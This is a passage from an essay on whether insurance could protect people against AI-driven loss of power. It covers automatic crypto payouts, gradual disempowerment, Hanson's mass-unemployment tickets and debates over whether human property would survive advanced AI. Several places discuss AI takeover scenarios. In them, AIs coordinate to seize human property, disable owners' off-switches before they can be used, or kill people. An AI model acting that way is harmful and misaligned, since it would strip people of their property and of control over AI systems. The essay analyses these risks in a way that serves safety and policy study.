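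A policy could try to avoid courts by paying automatically. For example, a program on a cryptocurrency network could hold coins and release them to policyholders when several news organisations reported a seizure of power. But the rulers could control the news organisations, shut down the network, or confiscate whatever people bought with the coins. The program would be more useful if it paid at the first signs of a seizure, while people could still spend the money. It would then insure against those signs, much as an asteroid policy can insure against the astronomers' announcement.

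Even a willing insurer would struggle to work out what it owed people for losing political control, which, unlike a factory, has no book value. Courts can sometimes value a lost vote, and in 1703 an English voter won damages after an official refused to let him vote. But he had lost only one vote, and elections continued. Many people might sell a single vote for $1,000, since it would hardly ever change the result, yet refuse to live under a permanent dictatorship for any sum. Paying eight billion people $1,000 each would cost $8 trillion and would probably compensate very few of them.

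### How people could lose influence gradually

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with the reasons economies and governments serve people at all. People vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Companies also need them as workers and customers, and states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, pay for labour makes up around 60% of GDP and consumer spending around 70%.

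If AI systems can do the same work better or more cheaply, much of that need disappears. In outline, Kulveit and colleagues expect the following:

1. Companies that replace staff with AI undercut those that don't, so their rivals have to follow.
2. People earn less of the economy's income and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI and less from workers. They also need fewer human soldiers and officials, so it costs them less to ignore their citizens.
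4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them to replace more people.

Nobody has to plan any of this, and each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that killed or impoverished its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that did people no good.

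Some remedies could make the loss of control worse. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can afford to eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less attentive to taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They think this could plausibly end in extinction, in which case the usual argument applies.

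Each step is plausible, but it is much less certain that the whole process would run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Voters might use their remaining power to interrupt that progress. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's growing independence from taxpayers. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals and army, so it is only a partial test.

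### Why gradual loss has no date, cause or defendant

An ordinary policy covers a loss that happens during a stated period. Suppose AI systems make 10% of companies' major decisions in 2027 and five percentage points more each year, reaching 90% in 2043. People would have lost much of their influence by then, but the loss could not be assigned to any one year. A policy could pay when the figure reached 50%, in 2035, although nothing special would happen that year. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures like this one, but they list the point at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question.

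The insurer would also anticipate the payout. If it sold cover one year at a time, then by 2034, with the figure at 45%, it would charge a premium nearly as large as the payout for the next year's cover. People would need to buy long-term cover well in advance.

Insurers have dealt with slow harm before. Workers breathed in asbestos for decades while their employers often changed insurers several times, and courts had to decide which policies should pay. But a doctor could diagnose the worker's disease, and the asbestos had come from particular companies. It would be much harder to show that a person had lost influence, or to say who had caused it.

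*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that gradual loss of control does not come from one agent causing one defining event. Suppose an accountant loses all her clients to an AI service. The clients wanted lower prices, the company that sold the service was competing lawfully, and the developer of the model may never have heard of her. She normally has no legal claim against any of them, so the developer's liability insurer would owe nothing, and the premium would not reflect her loss or the losses of millions like her.

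Creeping expropriation, the closest thing insurers cover today, also involves a series of small acts that can add up to a large loss. But an investor whose power station is gradually becoming worthless can identify one government and one asset. In gradual disempowerment, the acts would come from millions of companies, customers and voters, many of whom would also be victims.

### Why "AI controls the resources" is a poor trigger

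A policy can avoid the search for a culprit by paying when a measurable event happens. AI Frontiers suggested this for catastrophe bonds, with a trigger such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. One reader asked what it would mean for an AI to control resources held in a fund under the name of a person who did whatever the AI wanted.

This is a serious difficulty. Someone drafting the policy could try several definitions:

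- **An AI system owns $1 billion.** Under present American law this could never happen, because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot own anything.
- **An AI system invests $1 billion without human approval.** A company could avoid this by paying an employee to approve every trade without reading it. Some automated trading firms might also meet the definition already.
- **A fund follows an AI system's advice at least 99% of the time.** This would include managers who checked the advice carefully and found that it was nearly always good.

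A definition based on records can't easily distinguish a manager who agrees with the AI from one who has stopped thinking. A policyholder might therefore collect when nothing was wrong, or get nothing after losing all real influence.

Income is much easier to measure than control. A policy could pay if wages fell below 20% of national income, or if the policyholder's own earnings halved. But this would cover only the financial part of the loss. In relative disempowerment, someone's income might rise from $50,000 to $100,000 while their vote stopped mattering, and they would have no claim. In absolute disempowerment they would have a claim, but the payments would have to keep up with the price of food, housing and energy. The payments also would not restore anyone's influence over companies or governments.

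Gradual disempowerment could also weaken the courts that the policy would depend on. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to help write and interpret laws, and perhaps decide cases. Someone who bought a 30-year policy today might have to make a claim under rules that no human lawyer could understand.

### Hanson's insurance against losing most jobs

Sudden mass unemployment would be easier to insure against than a general loss of influence. Hanson, who proposed the formula for near misses, has long argued that people should insure against machines taking most jobs. He explained how in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

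The trigger is a fall in the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Hanson suggests the insurance might pay if the rate fell from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some agreed date. The assets are funds that own shares, bonds and property around the world, which should keep much of their value whether or not machines replace workers.

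The scheme then divides each fund into two tickets. One entitles its holder to the whole fund if machines take most jobs by the date, and the other does if they don't. Exactly one will pay out, so together they are worth the same as the fund.

Suppose a share of the fund costs $100 and there is a 10% chance that machines will take most jobs by 2040. If we ignore interest and attitudes to risk, a ticket that pays $100 of the fund if this happens costs $10. A worker who buys 1,000 of these tickets for $10,000 gets $100,000 of the fund if it happens. An investor can buy the opposite ticket for $90 and get $100 of the fund if it doesn't. As 2040 approaches, workers can switch to tickets with a later date. If mass unemployment starts to look likely, they can also sell tickets early to support themselves.

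Hanson's scheme avoids the usual problem of too many claims at once. If 100 million people each lost a $30,000 annual wage, an ordinary insurer would owe $3 trillion a year. Under Hanson's scheme, the assets are already set aside, and investors have agreed to give them up. Nobody needs to prove fault, and no single worker can trigger the payout by being lazy.

Under the suggested trigger, the tickets would pay nothing if labor force participation fell from 60% to 12%, or to 5% over 12 years, even though most workers would have lost their jobs in either case. Worse, people who lose their jobs still count as participating while they look for new ones, so millions of job-seekers could delay the payout. The share of adults who have jobs would be a better measure.

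Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, which is the right price for replacing one year's wages. If the job never came back, the worker would need $600,000 earning 5% a year to replace the income. Insuring that amount would cost $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. Many workers couldn't afford that, although Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy tickets for their employees and cities could buy them for their residents.

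Workers might also end up owning the wrong assets. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, warn that much of the wealth from AI is going to private companies, which ordinary pension savers cannot easily invest in. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel also expect cheap houses to gain little from automation, so Hanson's property funds might do badly. Stock market listings, such as the one Anthropic is planning, would help bring AI companies into the funds.

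Hanson hopes that people could use the ticket prices as a warning that machines were likely to take their jobs. But the prices also depend on how much the fund would be worth afterward. Suppose there is a 1% chance that machines take the jobs, but a share of the fund would then be worth $1,000 instead of $100. The ticket that pays if they do is worth $10, and the other is worth $99. An observer who divided $10 by the total of $109 would conclude the chance was about 9%.

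The price also gives AI developers no reason to be careful, since the workers pay it. But Hanson's scheme does offer real insurance, because there would be claimants, courts and a payer, and money would replace much of what people had lost, though not the purpose or companionship that some people find in their work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that everyone would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson replied that the change would be less harmful if more people had insurance.

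### Whether human property would last

The tickets would be useful only if people could still own things. Trammell and Patel largely assume this in their December 2025 essay. They argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. Unless governments tax capital heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest when the change came, or to their heirs. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a related argument, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so existing inequality never changes. In either case, a worker who owned part of a global fund would have something to live on.

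In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Trammell and Patel had tacitly assumed that property rights would last indefinitely. He quoted Yudkowsky, who compared this to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

Those who doubt that property would last point out that it depends on enforcement. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay from January 2026, describes property rights as entries in government databases that people already often ignore. The Aztecs' wealth did not stop the Spanish from taking their gold. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* adds that most economic models assume property is secure, although that requires a state with the power and the will to protect it.

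The best argument on the other side is that stealing from people would frighten everyone else who owned property. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the rest of the United States doesn't confiscate Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution or easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterward. When the Bolsheviks confiscated industry and crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed.

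Assadi therefore wants to let AI systems own property, so that they would also have something to lose. An AI that helped to rob people would have to worry that other AIs might rob it next. This worry does not depend on people being useful, so it could protect them even if they did no work and lived off their investments. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), he argues that the same worry would discourage AIs from killing people.

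Assadi says his argument would fail if one AI system became far more powerful than everyone else, because it would have nobody to fear. In January 2026 he put the chance of the kind of rapid self-improvement that might produce such a system at 5–10%, although he called the available data extremely noisy. He says the argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights, or if they agreed to respect only one another's property.

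The last possibility is the hardest to dismiss. In the 1830s the United States took the Cherokees' land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes then had less reason to trust its promises. But white Americans still trusted their own property rights, and the economy did not collapse. Alaskans are safer partly because other Americans see them as fellow citizens. AIs might easily see people as outsiders, as the authorities saw the Cherokees. Mowshowitz notes that societies have often taken property from groups that had wealth but little power.

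Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer another reason for AIs to leave people alone. They think that under present law, people and advanced AIs could each do best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other did. Yet both would be better off at peace. Letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue would allow both sides to gain from trade instead. But Assadi points out that this argument assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. If machines had taken most jobs, AIs would probably want very little of it, so the argument would be weakest when Hanson's tickets were due to pay.

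Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a different defence in reply to *On Owning Galaxies*. He agreed that people would get nothing if AI did not share human aims. But he argued that if AIs keep following their makers' written instructions, as he thinks they roughly do today, those instructions will probably tell them to obey the law. He added that rich people and officials would want to keep the present system, and there might not be time to replace it. Other commenters doubted that a company's leaders could resist giving themselves more power. Alexander thought a secret plan to do so would need too many people's help, which is a good reason to think it unlikely, though not impossible.

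People without property would have to rely on governments. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, so governments might go on supporting people who could no longer find work. But today's pensioners can vote, and they have children who work and pay taxes. A government that didn't need anyone's work might be less generous.

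Trammell and Ho compare ways to give people more security than a monthly payment would. A government could give everyone shares in companies, or even machines with a switch that lets the owner turn them off. If the government stopped respecting people's property, the owners of these machines could enforce their claims without a court by shutting down part of the economy, as striking workers do. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. The switches would also be useless against an AI system that could disable them first.

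Even secure property might not give people much influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who started with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. If AIs could own property and invested it better than people did, they would gradually come to own most of the world. A worker could still live comfortably on Hanson's fund, as long as its income kept up with the cost of living.

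The tickets would cost less if people thought property was unlikely to last. Suppose there is a 20% chance that machines take most jobs by 2040, and a 50% chance that people would then keep their property. If a share of the fund is worth $100 whenever people still own it, the ticket that pays if the jobs go is worth $10. If the chance that people would keep their property falls to 10%, the same ticket is worth only $2. Workers could then insure themselves for less, but if machines did take their jobs, there would be a 90% chance that they would lose the fund too.
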